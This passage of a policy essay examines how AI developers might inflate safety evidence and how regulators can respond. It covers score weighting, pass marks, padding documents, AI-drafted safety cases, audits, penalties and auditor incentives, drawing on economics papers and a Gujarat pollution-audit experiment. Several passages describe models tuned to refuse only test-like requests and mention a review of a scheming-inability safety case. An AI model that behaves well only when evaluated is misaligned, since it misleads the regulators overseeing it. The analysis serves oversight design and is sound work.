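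Training a model to refuse the dangerous requests in a test isn't cheating if the model learns to refuse other dangerous requests too, because it has become safer. The regulator has a problem when the score improves more than the behaviour. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) gives the example of defeat devices, software that made vehicles run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. A model that learned to refuse only requests that look like test questions would have the same fault, even if nobody at the company intended it.

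### Why higher stakes can muddle the evidence

Economists use *falsification* to mean spending resources or taking risks to make evidence look better than the facts behind it. A developer may spend engineering time, or risk a fine or a damaged reputation. If every developer can raise its score by exactly ten points and does, a regulator that knows this can subtract ten and learn as much as before, so the developers waste their effort without misleading anyone.

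Tolerating some falsification can be better than preventing it. Lacker and Weinberg showed this in 1989 for risk-sharing contracts in which one party can misreport, at a cost, what happened. Perez-Richet and Skreta summarise the result as showing that the best contract that gives nobody a reason to falsify may do worse than one that leads to falsification.

Regulators can no longer correct for inflated scores by subtracting a known amount when some developers are better at inflating them than others. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ in their *natural action*, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability*, how easily they can exceed it. For an AI developer, the natural action might be the test score it would get without any tuning.

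Suppose the untuned score is either 60 or 80. Unskilled developers can't inflate it, and skilled ones inflate it by more when more depends on the result:

| Developer | Untuned score | Reported when little is at stake | Reported when a lot is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, unskilled | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Weaker system, skilled | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Stronger system, unskilled | 80 | 80 | 80 |
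| Stronger system, skilled | 80 | 85 | 100 |

The regulator can work out every untuned score when little is at stake. When the stakes are high, a report of 80 could come from a stronger system or from a weaker one whose developer is good at gaming tests. Frankel and Kartik find that as stakes rise, people's behaviour generally reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

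An approval gate that blocks developers who fail a test also gives them a much stronger reason to inflate the result. Safety reports that companies wrote when nothing depended on them may therefore have been more informative than similar reports would be under a licensing law. A regulator shouldn't assume that a test that worked well in voluntary trials will work as well once billions of dollars depend on it.

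Frankel and Kartik also find that when more observers can see someone's behaviour, those who could already see it can learn less from it. A developer whose safety score goes to customers and investors as well as the regulator has more to gain from a high score, so the regulator may learn less from that score. Confidential reporting avoids this problem but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

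### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

A regulator can reduce inflation by making less depend on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how far the regulator should go. Suppose the regulator uses the reported score to estimate how safe a system is, then uses that estimate to decide how widely the developer can sell it. The *weight* is how many points the estimate rises for each one-point rise in the reported score. Developers inflate more when the weight is higher.

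If nobody inflated, the right weight would be 1. A regulator that uses this weight will find that developers start tuning and that high scores mean less than they used to. It might respond by lowering the weight, see developers tune less, and adjust again until the weight suits the reports it gets. In Frankel and Kartik's example it settles at about 0.68. They show that the regulator does better to choose a lower weight and keep to it, in this case 0.59. Their formula gives the average squared error for each weight, here as a share of the error from ignoring the reports altogether:

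| Weight on the reported score | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

All of these assume that the regulator also corrects for the average amount of inflation. Trusting the reports fully is no better than ignoring them. At a weight of 0.68, the regulator makes the best use of the reports it receives, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm, and it makes the reports more accurate by reducing tuning.

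Most of the improvement comes from recognising that developers inflate their evidence. Lowering the weight on their reports from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the remaining error by only about 9%. The gain can be much larger if the developers with the worst systems are also the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, and the same could be true of AI companies. In an extreme case, a regulator that commits to the best weight in advance learns almost everything. One that keeps adjusting ends up with a higher weight and does hardly better than if it ignored the reports.

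The regulator will find it difficult to keep to the lower weight of 0.59. Once developers respond to it by tuning less, their reports become reliable enough to justify a weight of about 0.74, and the regulator will want to rely on them more. If developers expect the regulator to raise the weight, they will tune as much as before. A scoring rule that the regulator has published in advance and can't easily change would help it keep to the lower weight.

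The result also assumes that gaming ability has no value in itself. Frankel and Kartik note that the advice can reverse if the evaluator cares enough about that ability. An employer, for example, might want workers who are good at improving their results. An AI regulator has less reason to value skill at passing its tests, unless the same skill helps the developer fix real faults.

### Designing a pass mark that developers will game

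Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so the regulator can't simply make its response less sensitive to the score. Perez-Richet and Skreta study how to design a test for this kind of decision when the test-taker can secretly falsify the input. In their model, falsification has the same known cost for everyone, and the cost rises with the amount falsified. Even so, a simple pass mark loses information, because developers just below it inflate their scores to reach it, and the regulator can't tell them from developers that reached it without falsifying.

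Suppose the regulator wants to approve systems that truly score at least 80, approval is worth 100 to the developer, and each point of inflation costs 5. With a pass mark of 80, developers whose systems truly score between 60 and 80 gain by inflating their scores, so the regulator approves every system above 60. With a pass mark of 100, a developer whose system truly scores 80 can just afford the 20 points it needs, but one whose system scores 79 would have to spend 105 to gain 100, so it gives up. The regulator then approves exactly the systems it wants to, although nearly all of them have inflated scores. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*.

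If inflation costs only 4 a point and no score can exceed 100, a pass mark of 100 isn't enough, because a developer that truly scores 78 can reach it for 88 and gain 12. The best test then offers some chance of approval to developers that report lower scores honestly:

| True score | Cost of inflating to 100 | Chance of approval without inflating | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 60% | Inflates and passes |
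| 80 | 80 | 20% | Inflates and passes |
| 78 | 88 | 12% | Reports 78 and has a 12% chance |
| 75 | 100 | 0% | Reports 75 and fails |

The developer with 78 expects to gain 12 whether or not it inflates, and the model assumes that indifferent developers do what the regulator prefers, so this developer does not inflate. The regulator approves its system 12% of the time instead of always. If inflation is cheaper still, the regulator must also reject some systems with a perfect score, because otherwise too many very unsafe developers would find a perfect score worth reaching.

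The advice to set the pass mark above the level the regulator really wants seems sound for AI, but the advice to approve some substandard systems at random doesn't, at least for systems that could cause a catastrophe. No official would want to defend approving a dangerous model because of a rule that gave it a 12% chance of passing. The test is also wasteful, since a developer that truly scores 80 must spend 80 on making its system look better. The discussion-paper version of *Test Design under Falsification* warns that these costs can be large and that the best test for the regulator may be bad for society.

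The regulator would also need to know how much it costs developers to inflate their evidence, and AI makes many kinds of inflation cheaper. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when falsification costs nothing, the regulator can get useful information only if it can detect the falsification. Detection allows a test with more than two grades, where a grade means less the more the developer has falsified. For instance, the regulator could approve a system with a middle grade if it finds no sign of falsification, and reject it otherwise. A developer that could honestly earn approval with the middle grade would then risk rejection by falsifying to get a higher one. The abstract of *Test Design Under Falsification* describes an earlier version of the model, in which the best test of this type never fails a good system and preserves at least half the value of knowing the truth, though it passes some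 bad systems.

An AI regulator might detect that a model was tuned to a test by searching its training data for the test's questions, or by comparing its score on those questions with its score on new ones. A large gap would be good evidence of tuning, and the regulator could discount the first score accordingly.

### Choosing a favourable scope or favourable assumptions

A developer can also get better evidence by narrowing its claims. It might test a model only in English, or without the tools that customers will connect to it. Some limit is necessary, and a narrow scope does no harm if the developer keeps the system within it. But the document misleads the regulator when the system people use differs from the one it describes. Singh, Nan and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed the version on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was the one a company offered to its customers.

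The work on selected samples also applies when a developer chooses which hazards to report. Di Tillio and colleagues discuss exam candidates who choose which questions to answer, and researchers who give a new treatment to the healthiest patients. Suppose a developer tests its model for ten hazards and writes about only the three with the best results. The regulator can infer that the other seven went worse only if it knows about those tests. This kind of selection is harder to correct for than repeated runs of one test, because the regulator has to know which hazards the developer could have examined.

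Assumptions can change the conclusion more than any test result. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe by multiplying four numbers:

- how many people will try to misuse the model
- how often it will help them
- how often that help will be enough
- how often nobody will stop them in time.

If the developer makes each of the four numbers three times too low, the final estimate is 81 times too low. A claimed risk of one in ten million would then be about one in 120,000. Each number might look reasonable to a reviewer, since nobody knows any of them to within a factor of three. A developer can also make these choices without meaning to mislead anyone.

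A regulator can guard against favorable assumptions without deciding which numbers are right, by asking the developer to repeat the calculation with every assumption three times worse. If the risk is still acceptable, the choice of assumptions didn't matter much; otherwise, the regulator knows which numbers need better evidence. The scope of the safety case needs a similar check, and the case should lapse once the developer changes the system or its users in a way the document excluded.

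### Burying weak points in volume

A developer that discloses every run, assumption and excluded hazard can still hide the important ones among thousands of unimportant ones. Suppose a safety case has one page with a serious weakness, and a reviewer, who has time to check 100 pages properly, picks them at random. The reviewer has a 50% chance of finding the weakness if the document is 200 pages long, but only a 5% chance if it is 2,000 pages long. The developer has disclosed the weakness in both cases, and AI can draft the extra 1,800 pages at almost no cost.

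Wendy Wagner, a law professor, describes how this happens to US agencies in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Her main examples are the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances. When the agency writes a rule, companies send it comments, memoranda and technical studies, and the law requires it to consider everything. Companies don't have to limit what they send or pay for the time the agency spends reading it. Wagner contrasts this with appeal courts, which limit a brief's page count, margins and type size so that lawyers have to pick their best arguments.

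She calls the result *information capture*, in which a party gains control over a decision by supplying far more information than it needs to make its point. The older idea of regulatory capture involves officials who want a company's support or a future job, but information capture works even on officials who oppose what the company wants, because they run out of time. The company doesn't have to intend this. Careful lawyers send too much rather than too little because the rules reward it.

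A large volume of material also drives away the people who might find its weak points. Wagner argues that public interest groups lack the money and expertise to read everything, and that highly technical disputes are hard to explain to their donors. When these groups drop out, the agency has to sort through the material alone, while the companies that submitted it can threaten to sue.

The comparison with safety cases isn't exact, because an agency writing a rule has to deal with whatever it receives, whereas a regulator whose approval is required can reject a safety case it can't follow. The developer therefore loses by being unclear. This protection disappears if the law approves a system automatically when the regulator hasn't objected by a deadline, since every extra page then uses up some of the regulator's time. A safety case may also have no opponents from the start, because much of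 it is confidential and outside groups never see it.

Wagner's remedy is to make those who supply information do more to sort it. An AI regulator could set a page limit for the main argument and require the developer to begin with the strongest evidence against its own claim. The developer would still have to make the full records available, so that it couldn't use the limit as another excuse for leaving things out. A developer that put its worst result deep in the document would then have broken a rule, even though it had disclosed the result.

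Wagner also suggests setting the dominant companies against one another, so that each has a reason to point out what matters in the others' submissions. Frontier developers have the expertise to criticise a rival's safety case and would gain from delaying the rival's release. But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate, and few companies would willingly show a competitor how they train their models.

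## What changes when AI writes the documents

Engineers can take months to write a long safety case by hand, but AI can draft one in much less time. If AI cuts the cost of drafting by the same proportion for safe and unsafe developers, the regulator can simply ask for more, but the screen fails if AI closes the *cost gap*, the amount by which meeting a requirement costs an unsafe developer more than a safe one. With deployment worth 100 to both developers, as before:

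| Effect of AI | Safe developer's cost per unit of rigour | Unsafe developer's cost per unit | Rigour needed to deter the unsafe developer | What that costs the safe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Cuts both costs by 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 200 | 40 |
| Helps the unsafe developer more | 0.2 | 0.3 | 333 | 67 |
| Makes the costs equal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 500 | 100, its entire gain |

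Even the proportional cut causes a practical problem, because somebody has to read ten times as much documentation.

AI drafting probably helps careless developers more than safe ones, because language models are good at turning old logs and messages into a plausible account of decisions that nobody explained at the time. But it doesn't fix the faults that a careless developer's tests turn up. It also reduces the work of filling in the forms required of every developer, so safe developers can distinguish themselves from careless ones with less effort. AI drafting therefore does the most damage to the screen where the regulator was relying on the writing itself being difficult.

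### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence of what happens to a screen when writing takes little effort comes from Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs by submitting a price and a brief cover letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each letter fitted the job, and click records to estimate how long the applicant spent on the letter.

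Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, applicants spent about a minute and a half on each application on average. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. The letters worked much like schooling in Spence's model.

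By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. Letters written with the site's own AI tool scored more than twice as high as the average letter before ChatGPT, and the ones that took longer tended to score lower. Letter scores varied more than before, so the letters hadn't all become alike, but a high score no longer predicted good work. The time an applicant spent on a letter still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it.

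Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by modeling the market with data from before ChatGPT, then simulating what would happen if employers could learn nothing from letters. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers choose mainly on price. The simulation is more extreme than what happened, because employers in 2024 still put some value, perhaps mistakenly, on a good letter.

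*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines what happened when the site launched its AI tool in April 2023. Its figures are all estimates from observed behaviour, based on eight months of bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

The first comparison covered 18,248 workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. Access made cover letters more tailored, measured by how closely their wording matched the job post. The increase was 0.16 standard deviations across everyone with access, and 1.31 for letters that workers wrote with the tool because they had access. Workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most, so the tool narrowed the differences between letters that employers had been using to judge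 applicants.

Cui and colleagues then compared the whole market before and after the launch, using 5.65 million bids. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (the employer contacting the applicant for a private chat) fell by 52%. This comparison has no control group, so other changes may have contributed, such as the release of GPT-4 a month before the tool. But the decline appeared within a month of the launch and lasted for the rest of the study.

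The link also weakened by 36% for letters written without the site's tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some applicants who didn't use the site's tool may have used other AI tools, but those who wrote their own letters probably lost some of the benefit too. Regulators could similarly discount a safety case that a developer worked hard to write itself.

Employers turned to evidence that AI couldn't write for the applicant. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the site, grew by 22%. If regulators respond similarly, they will rely more on a developer's record, which favours established companies over safe newcomers. A company's record is also less informative when its near misses stay private.

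Reliance on tailored letters fell by 51% among employers who had hired someone in the three months before the launch, compared with about 29% among those who hadn't. A safety regulator may adjust slowly, since it reviews few frontier models and may have read few safety cases written without AI.

The effects on the market were smaller than these percentages suggest. Even before the tool, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. Total hiring could stay the same while employers hired less able people, and five months may be too short to detect this. Still, neither study directly observed the shift towards less able workers that Galdin and Silbert simulated.

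### Collapse or a new equilibrium

A signal that takes less effort to produce may still work if people send more of it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* predicts several possible equilibria, depending partly on how companies price AI. In the model, candidates can demonstrate their ability through written work, which AI can help them produce, and through harder evidence, such as a supervised work trial. AI saves more effort for weaker candidates than for stronger ones.

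Suppose being recognised as strong is worth 60. Without AI, each unit of written quality costs a weaker candidate 5 and a stronger one 4. The stronger candidate can prove their ability by producing 12 units at a cost of 48. The weaker candidate would gain nothing by matching this, because it would cost them the full 60.

Now suppose AI lowers the cost per unit to 1 for the weaker candidate and 0.9 for the stronger. Twelve units no longer distinguish the candidates, because the weaker one can produce them for 12. Deterring imitation takes 60 units, which cost the stronger candidate 54. The employer can still tell the two apart, but the stronger candidate spends more than before, despite the much lower cost per unit, because AI has reduced the ratio of their costs from 1.25 to 1.11.

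A membership fee can change the outcome. Suppose 90% of candidates are strong and joining the AI service costs 40, on top of the usage charges already included. The model then has an equilibrium in which everyone submits ten units of quality. Weaker candidates use AI at a cost of 50, and stronger ones write by hand at a cost of 40. The employer can't tell them apart, so it values each at the average, which is 54 more than it would pay a candidate it knew to be weak. A stronger candidate would gain only another 6 by proving their ability, but would have to write more than 100 units to do so, spending at least 90 extra. Writing slightly more wouldn't prove it, because each extra unit costs a stronger candidate 4 by hand and a weaker candidate only 1 with AI.

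Frontier developers can use their own AI systems without paying a membership fee, so their situation is closer to the model's no-fee case, in which separation survives but takes more output. This prediction assumes that the better type still finds output easier to produce than the worse type does when it uses AI. For safety cases, this means a safe developer must need less work than an unsafe developer to check and correct an AI draft. That is plausible if both have to make the draft true, but not if the unsafe developer only has to make it convincing.

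Harder evidence also helps in the model because stronger candidates have their greatest cost advantage in producing it. If the employer can accept enough of this evidence, candidates separate without any extra written work, and nobody buys AI assistance. But in one example, a smaller increase leaves the employer knowing less, because the AI provider switches from selling to stronger candidates to selling to weaker ones. This seems a minor worry for frontier AI, where developers supply their own AI assistance.

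### AI drafts of safety cases

Engineers are already trying out AI for writing assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies it to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, quote a roadmap in which the US Federal Aviation Administration expects similar tools to generate certification documents automatically.

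In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people write good cases because they struggle or in spite of it. If engineers discover hazards while trying to justify what they write, they may miss those hazards when a model writes for them. If they struggle mostly with formatting and cross-references, AI saves time and little is lost. Both probably happen, and a regulator can't tell from the finished document how much thinking went into it.

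AI drafting can also remove signs of carelessness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a human review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims against its developers' wishes. Two reviewers each took a branch of the argument, checked the logic of every element and then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, steps without a stated justification and unanswered objections.

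An AI editor could probably complete the claim in a safety document, define its terms and supply a plausible justification for each step without anybody learning more about the model. A regulator would then lose whatever it could have inferred from the flaws in the original draft. AI can also produce an argument that has the right structure but lacks a crucial link between the evidence and the claim, and the gap is harder to notice when the rest is well written.

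### AI reviewers

AI could help regulators read safety documents faster, just as it helps developers write them faster. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) cite an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers of such cases sometimes spend so much effort finding the argument that they mainly check its presentation.

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to prompt four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Most of the models reviewed the cases relatively well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. But they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews. These models are now well behind the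 best available, so current ones may do better.

The study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A coherent, informative review can still miss a serious flaw, so a regulator would also want to know what share of serious flaws a model misses. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) discusses tools that use language models to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why an argument might fail. It describes them as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement.

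Even a mediocre AI tool could help a reviewer find a weakness buried in a long document. In the earlier example, a reviewer with time to check 100 of 2,000 pages had a 5% chance of finding the one with the serious weakness. Suppose an AI tool scans every page, flags the weak one 80% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. The reviewer then has about 20 flagged pages to read and an 80% chance of finding the weakness. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of the sound pages, the reviewer has time for only half of the flagged pages but still has about a 40% chance of finding the weakness.

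The developer can use AI reviewers too. If it has the same tool, it can rewrite the weak page until the tool no longer flags it. The reviewer would then read the 20 wrongly flagged pages and have time for 80 others chosen at random, which gives a 4% chance of finding the weakness, slightly lower than with no tool. The regulator should therefore keep its exact prompts and methods private and change them between reviews. It may also need a model from a company other than the one under review.

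*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that US agencies can get useful analysis from language models, but that staff must review the output rigorously and agencies must design their procedures to ensure this. Otherwise, a company could use AI to write a document that an official approves after reading only an AI summary of it.

### What the cover letters don't show

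The Freelancer studies show that prose in job applications can lose its value as a signal. Applying this to safety cases is an inference, and it is strongest for persuasive writing, such as explanations of why a safeguard is adequate. The studies don't show that test results or access for outside evaluators lose their value. If a model helps with 30% of dangerous requests, better writing won't change that number. But AI could make test results less reliable in other ways, such as by making it easier to run many tests and report only the best result.

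A safety case also takes far more work than a cover letter. The average applicant spent a minute and a half on the letter, so an AI tool could save very little effort. Much of the work behind a good safety case happens before anyone starts writing.

Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing to persuade and writing to inform. AI weakens a costly signal when the writer wants to look better than others, but it can improve communication when the writer wants the reader to understand. A developer reporting a hazard it has already fixed might use AI to explain the problem more clearly, which would benefit the regulator. The same developer has an incentive to persuade instead if an honest explanation could lead the regulator to deny approval.

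On Freelancer, the effort behind an application remained informative after AI arrived, but employers couldn't observe it. A regulator can observe some of a developer's effort by requiring it to submit test plans, results and records of decisions as the work happens. A developer that later uses AI to write a convincing history of careful work can't add it to the records the regulator already has.

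## Audits, penalties and staged release

A developer that invents a history of careful work is at risk only if somebody checks that history against the system, the logs and what the staff remember. With AI drafting, a false safety case may take no more effort to write than a true one, but such checks can make filing the false one more costly again, because the developer has to fear an audit.

### How large the penalty must be

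Let G be what an unsafe developer gains by deploying its system with a false document instead of holding it back. Let q be the probability that somebody detects the falsehood, and P the penalty that follows. The developer has no reason to lie if

q·P ≥ G

If deployment is worth $5 billion and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must be at least $25 billion, which is about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $100 billion, and with a 50% chance, $10 billion would be enough.

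This assumes that the developer keeps its $5 billion even when the regulator catches it. If the regulator takes that money too, the developer keeps $4 billion on average, and a further penalty of $20 billion is enough to deter it.

A law that punishes only actual harm makes detection much less likely. If there is a 1% chance that an unsafe system causes a disaster that investigators can trace to it, the penalty would have to be $500 billion to deter the developer. An audit can expose a false statement before anyone is hurt, so a smaller penalty can be enough.

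Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 2% of honest developers, a $25 billion penalty costs an honest developer $500 million on average. An unsafe developer still expects to lose ten times as much, a far wider gap than the cost of writing safety documentation could plausibly produce. But a safe start-up with only $300 million to gain would stay out of the market, so large penalties require accurate audits and a fair appeals process.

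Raising the chance of detection takes staff and access. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that bank regulators see hundreds or thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter. Frontier AI developers face far less oversight.

Like a costly document, the threat of a penalty doesn't deter an overconfident developer, because it doesn't expect an audit to find anything.

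### Developers that cannot pay

A start-up with $2 billion in assets can lose at most $2 billion, even if the penalty is $25 billion. A 20% chance of detection therefore costs it $400 million on average, which it would risk for a gain of $5 billion. The same problem arises with established companies when the harm is large enough, because bankruptcy limits what anyone can collect from them.

Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can't pay more in any period than it earned from sales in that period. Charging the developer for harm after it occurs then fails, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it can pay. A tax on expected harm leads to a better final decision on release, but still to the wrong amount of testing beforehand. Compulsory testing followed by a decision on approval works as well as it does without the limit, because it doesn't depend on collecting money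 after a disaster.

Regulators could also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer, and it can charge careless developers more. However, Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. If no insurer will cover frontier AI, requiring insurance amounts to banning it.

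A regulator could also penalise the managers who sign the documents. A manager usually gains much less from a release than the company does. If she expects a $10 million bonus and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty needs to seem at least as bad to her as losing $50 million. A fine might not deter her, because the company could reimburse it. A long prison sentence or a lifetime ban from the industry might be enough, and either would still apply if the company went bankrupt.

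Personal liability works less well if the law punishes only statements that the manager knew were false, because she then has a reason not to ask awkward questions. The law could instead make her liable if she signs without investigating properly, though this might discourage cautious people from taking the job.

Losing access to the market can hurt a company that has few assets but good prospects. If the start-up expects $40 billion in future profits from the market, a 20% chance of exclusion costs it an expected $8 billion, which is more than the $5 billion it would gain by lying. The threat is weaker against a company that will fail unless it releases its next model. It may also be weak against a very successful company, if so many hospitals and government offices use its products that nobody believes the government would exclude it.

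### Choosing which reports to audit

Thorough audits are expensive, so a regulator needs to decide where to use them. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) analyses a similar problem for two people who share risk. One of them sees his own income, and the other must pay for a check to learn it. Checking every report would waste money, so it is better to set a fixed payment and check only when the first person says he earned too little to make it.

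Bank loans work in much the same way. A borrower who repays in full could be richer than he admits, but the bank doesn't need to know. If he says he can't repay, the bank looks at his accounts, because a dishonest borrower would say the same.

The regulator should focus its audits on reports that claim low risk. If a rule lets developers release low-risk models freely but requires expensive safeguards for high-risk ones, developers gain by understating risk. A developer that reports high risk has to adopt the safeguards, so it has no reason to exaggerate and the regulator can take its word.

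The regulator doesn't have to audit every low-risk claim either. Townsend noted that checking at random can be cheaper than always checking. Suppose a false claim of low risk is worth $1 billion to a developer, the penalty is $10 billion, and an audit catches a false claim half the time. Auditing 20% of low-risk claims is then enough to cancel the gain, because a false claim has a 10% chance of being caught and so an expected penalty of $1 billion. If six of ten developers claim low risk and each audit costs $10 million, the regulator spends $12 million on average, compared with $100 million for auditing all ten.

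The saving depends on a large penalty that the developer can pay. If the regulator can collect at most $2 billion, it has to audit every claim of low risk. It must also keep auditing when it finds nothing. If the policy works, nobody lies, and the audits begin to look like a waste of money. But if the regulator stops them to save $12 million, developers have a reason to lie again.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

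The discussion so far has assumed that the auditor is honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when auditors have a reason to be dishonest.

Since 1996, Gujarat's highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each plant hired and paid its own state-certified auditor. The rules looked strict, since audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

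In practice, plants could shop around for a favourable report. Plants that kept the old system during the experiment said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The state regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Because the regulator didn't follow up on the audits, industry went to court to have the requirement abolished, but lost.

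The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
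- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the other plants, without telling the auditors or basing their pay on the results. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed that the plant was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, so they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

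Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came mostly from the incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants reduced their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More honest reporting therefore led plants to pollute less, though this depended on the regulator being willing to punish violations.

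The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work, even with some repeat readings. If auditors got higher pay but no checks, they could take the money and still report whatever the plant wanted. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped on its own.

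Plants under the new system were also no more likely to take part, and honest auditors couldn't report on plants that didn't let them in. In the first year, 70% of plants under the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant in that year or the next.

The deterrence condition helps explain why such modest payments worked. An auditor who lies for a client gains a few hundred dollars and some repeat business, while the plant may save far more, so deterring the auditor takes a much smaller penalty than deterring the plant. But the plant could offer a larger bribe, and a developer with $5 billion at stake could offer a very large one, so an AI auditor would need to have more to lose.

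### Outside reviewers of AI companies

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes how AI developers have moved from testing their models entirely in-house to bringing in outside groups. These include the non-profits METR and Apollo Research and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which Anthropic hired in 2023 to study whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon.

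Under the arrangements OpenAI made in 2026, the company still chooses its outside reviewers, as companies did under the old system in Gujarat. It also decides what they examine, so even an honest reviewer can give an incomplete picture, as happened with the outside review of the Hugging Face attack.

A research group that refuses the developer's money still has a conflict of interest, because it needs access to unreleased models and may worry that the developer won't invite it back after a harsh report. Apollo has the right to disclose if OpenAI refuses to attest, but that right doesn't help a reviewer whom OpenAI never invites back.

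There is no evidence here that any of these groups has slanted a report, and their reputations for independence matter a lot to them. Gujarat's auditors had customers who wanted leniency, whereas an AI company that invites a well-known critic may want a report that outsiders will believe. That incentive could weaken once the law requires a favourable report before release, because the company would then need approval more than credibility.

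To copy the Gujarat experiment, the regulator would assign reviewers and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. A second team would repeat a random sample of the reviewers' tests. Repeating tests is easier for AI than for pollution in one way, because the second team can test exactly the same version of a model, while a chimney's emissions change from day to day. It is harder in another way, because pollution auditors use standard instruments, while two AI testers may reasonably disagree about how to look for a dangerous capability. The regulator would have to pay reviewers for finding real faults as well as for matching the second team's results. Otherwise, reviewers could earn full pay by agreeing on easy tests.

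Random assignment also needs enough qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three or four groups can test a frontier model for a particular danger, a lottery among them still stops the developer from choosing its reviewer, but each group will soon know every developer well.

### A market in private regulators

Hadfield, a law professor, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose a larger role for outside organisations. Under their system of *regulatory markets*, the government would license private regulators and require each AI developer to buy the services of one. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve them. A regulator that didn't deliver those results could lose its licence.

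Proponents of licensed private regulators argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while leaving the rules to industry would let companies make decisions that belong to the public. Competition would give private regulators a reason to invest in better testing and monitoring methods. They are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because all of them must meet the government's standard to keep their licences.

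Developers would still choose and pay their regulators, and could switch to another. This makes the proposal look rather like the system in Gujarat that failed:

| | Gujarat's old system | The Gujarat experiment | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor or regulator | The plant | A lottery | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer, at the market price |
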